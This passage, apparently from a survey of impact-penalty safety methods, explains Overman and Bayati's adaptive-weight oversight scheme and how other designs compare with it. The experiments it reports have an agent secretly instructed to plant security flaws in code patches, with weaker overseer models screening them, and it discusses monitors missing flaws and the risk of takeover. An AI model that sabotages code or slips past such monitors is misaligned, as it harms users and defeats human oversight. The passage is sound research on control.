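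The belief-based measure defines impact even when the agent can't see everything, but the theorem gives little assurance about an agent that plans far ahead. Nayebi suggests measuring R from a language model's internal representations and says existing signals work for chats of about 4,000 tokens. Agents that use tools for hours would need richer training data.

### A weight that adjusts during use

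Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, identify three limitations of the original AUP. It requires the optimal value of every auxiliary goal, it gives no principled way to choose μ, and it doesn't guarantee how often the agent will cause harm. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, replaces the optimal values with scores from a group of overseers. An overseer can be a smaller language model, a simple rule or anything else that assigns a number to an action. The penalty is

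R(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

where qᵢ is an overseer's score and a₀ is a conservative action, such as doing nothing. The agent picks the action with the highest value of U − μR, where U is its own score for the action. After each step, the method takes a measurement ℓ of the harm, from 0 to 1, and updates the weight:

new μ = old μ + η(ℓ − α)

α is the rate of harm the designers will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, a harmful action raises μ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions cancel the effect of one harmful action, which keeps the rate near one in twenty.

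Overman and Bayati prove that after n steps the average harm is at most

α + ((μ̄ − μ₀)/η + 1)/n

where μ₀ is the starting weight and μ̄ is a weight at which the agent always chooses a₀. If μ̄ is 3 higher than μ₀ and η is 0.3, the second term adds about 3.7 percentage points after 300 steps, and it shrinks as n grows. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. It assumes that a₀ is always harmless, that every other action gets some penalty, and that someone observes the harm after each step.

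The overseers' quality affects how large μ must become. If a harmful action is worth at most 1 more to the agent than a₀ and always has a penalty of at least 0.5, setting μ to 2 prevents every harmful action. If the overseers' scores contain errors that total 0.2, the penalty can fall to 0.1, and μ may have to reach 10.

### Sabotaged code and text games

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. Half the time, the agent writing the most thorough patch had secret instructions to include a security flaw. The least thorough patch never contained a planted flaw and served as a₀. Ten overseers, all running the weaker model Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing only four random files from the project.

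The table compares the results with a simple alternative that ignores the overseers. This alternative randomly picks the most thorough patch just often enough to match the rate of sabotage, and otherwise picks the least thorough one. The last column is calculated from the results for those two patches.

| Method | Sabotaged patches chosen | Issues solved | Issues solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
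| Always the least thorough patch | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept sabotage close to its target, but this alone doesn't show that the overseers recognised sabotage, because the controller could meet the target with useless overseers by choosing a₀ most of the time. At the targets in the table, the method solved only about one to four more of the 300 issues than random choice would. This may be because the penalty uses absolute differences, so a thorough patch that the overseers rate far above a₀ gets the same penalty as one they rate equally far below it.

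The controller adapted well when conditions changed. In another test, the probability of sabotage instructions rose from 20% to 80% for a hundred issues. With a target of 5%, the controller kept the sabotage rate at 6.1% during that period, compared with 18.2% for a majority vote with an adjustable threshold.

The results in text games give more support to the overseers. Overman and Bayati used two games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels unethical choices. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, an unrestricted agent had a violation rate of 21.5% and an average reward of 54.0. With a target violation rate of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% and the reward was 55.5. Always choosing the action with the fewest violations earned 35.0, so mixing that policy with the unrestricted agent to reach the same 12.7% rate would earn roughly 46. In *Pendragon Rising*, a target of 10% reduced the violation rate from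 30.0% to 8.2% but also reduced the reward from 435 to 332.

Overman and Bayati also compared their method with AUP at a fixed weight. An agent crossed a grid where animals were common in summer and scarce in winter. At about the same rate of harmful steps, the agent earned a total reward of 70 with the adjustable weight and 62 with the fixed weight. In sample runs of 70 steps, it caused less harm in summer with the adjustable weight (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19), so total harm was slightly higher. Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off, because the agent explored more when each step put fewer animals at risk. But the controller records only whether a step caused harm, so it can't distinguish killing one animal from killing many.

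### How far this answers the criticism

These experiments partly answer Osogami's objection. Software projects and text games are much more complex than the early grid worlds, and the code overseers worked with only a small part of each project. An AUP-style penalty can evidently work in such environments when scores replace optimal values.

However, the method depends on observing harm. Overman and Bayati planted the flaws themselves, so they always knew when the agent chose a sabotaged patch. In ordinary use, somebody has to find the flaws. If inspectors miss half of them, the controller will keep the detected rate at 5% while the true rate is 10%. Overman and Bayati show that random errors in measuring harm average out over time, but a consistent bias doesn't.

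Unlike the original AUP, the scores also don't measure how an action would change what the agent could do later, because the overseers judged only whether a patch looked suspicious or an action seemed unethical. Designers could ask them about long-term effects, but the overseers would then need to make the kind of forecast that Armstrong required of the agent.

Osogami's main concern is human extinction, and Overman and Bayati say their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. Its weight rises only after harm occurs, which is too late if the first harmful action is a takeover. Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent can take without human involvement. In the simplest version, if experience shows that every sequence of T − 1 actions has very low risk, the agent may take T. This doesn't require anyone to observe the state of the world, but it assumes that risk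 grows gradually. Armstrong and Levinstein's warning about lowering μ in small steps applies here too, since the next step might make a takeover possible.

The following table compares what each design requires.

| Design | Physical concepts | Self-estimation | Baseline | Task goal and weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's comet design | The switch event, the wire and a noisy slice of spacetime | What an ideal version of the agent's own estimator would conclude | The AI was never switched on | A bounded goal that is safe to pursue through the output channel; designers choose μ |
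| Relative reachability | States described at a suitable level of detail | Which states the agent could reach | Usually inaction from the previous moment on | A task reward; designers choose μ |
| AUP | Whatever the auxiliary goals refer to | How well the agent could pursue each auxiliary goal | Doing nothing for one step | A reward that designers can correct later; designers choose μ |
| Nayebi's version | Features such as a working off-switch | How the agent's beliefs will change | The world as the agent currently believes it to be | A bounded reward; designers set widely separated weights |
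| Overman and Bayati's version | No fixed list, but overseers must recognise suspicious actions | None for the penalty, because overseers supply the scores | A designated action that is always harmless | The agent's own score for each action; μ adjusts after observed harm |
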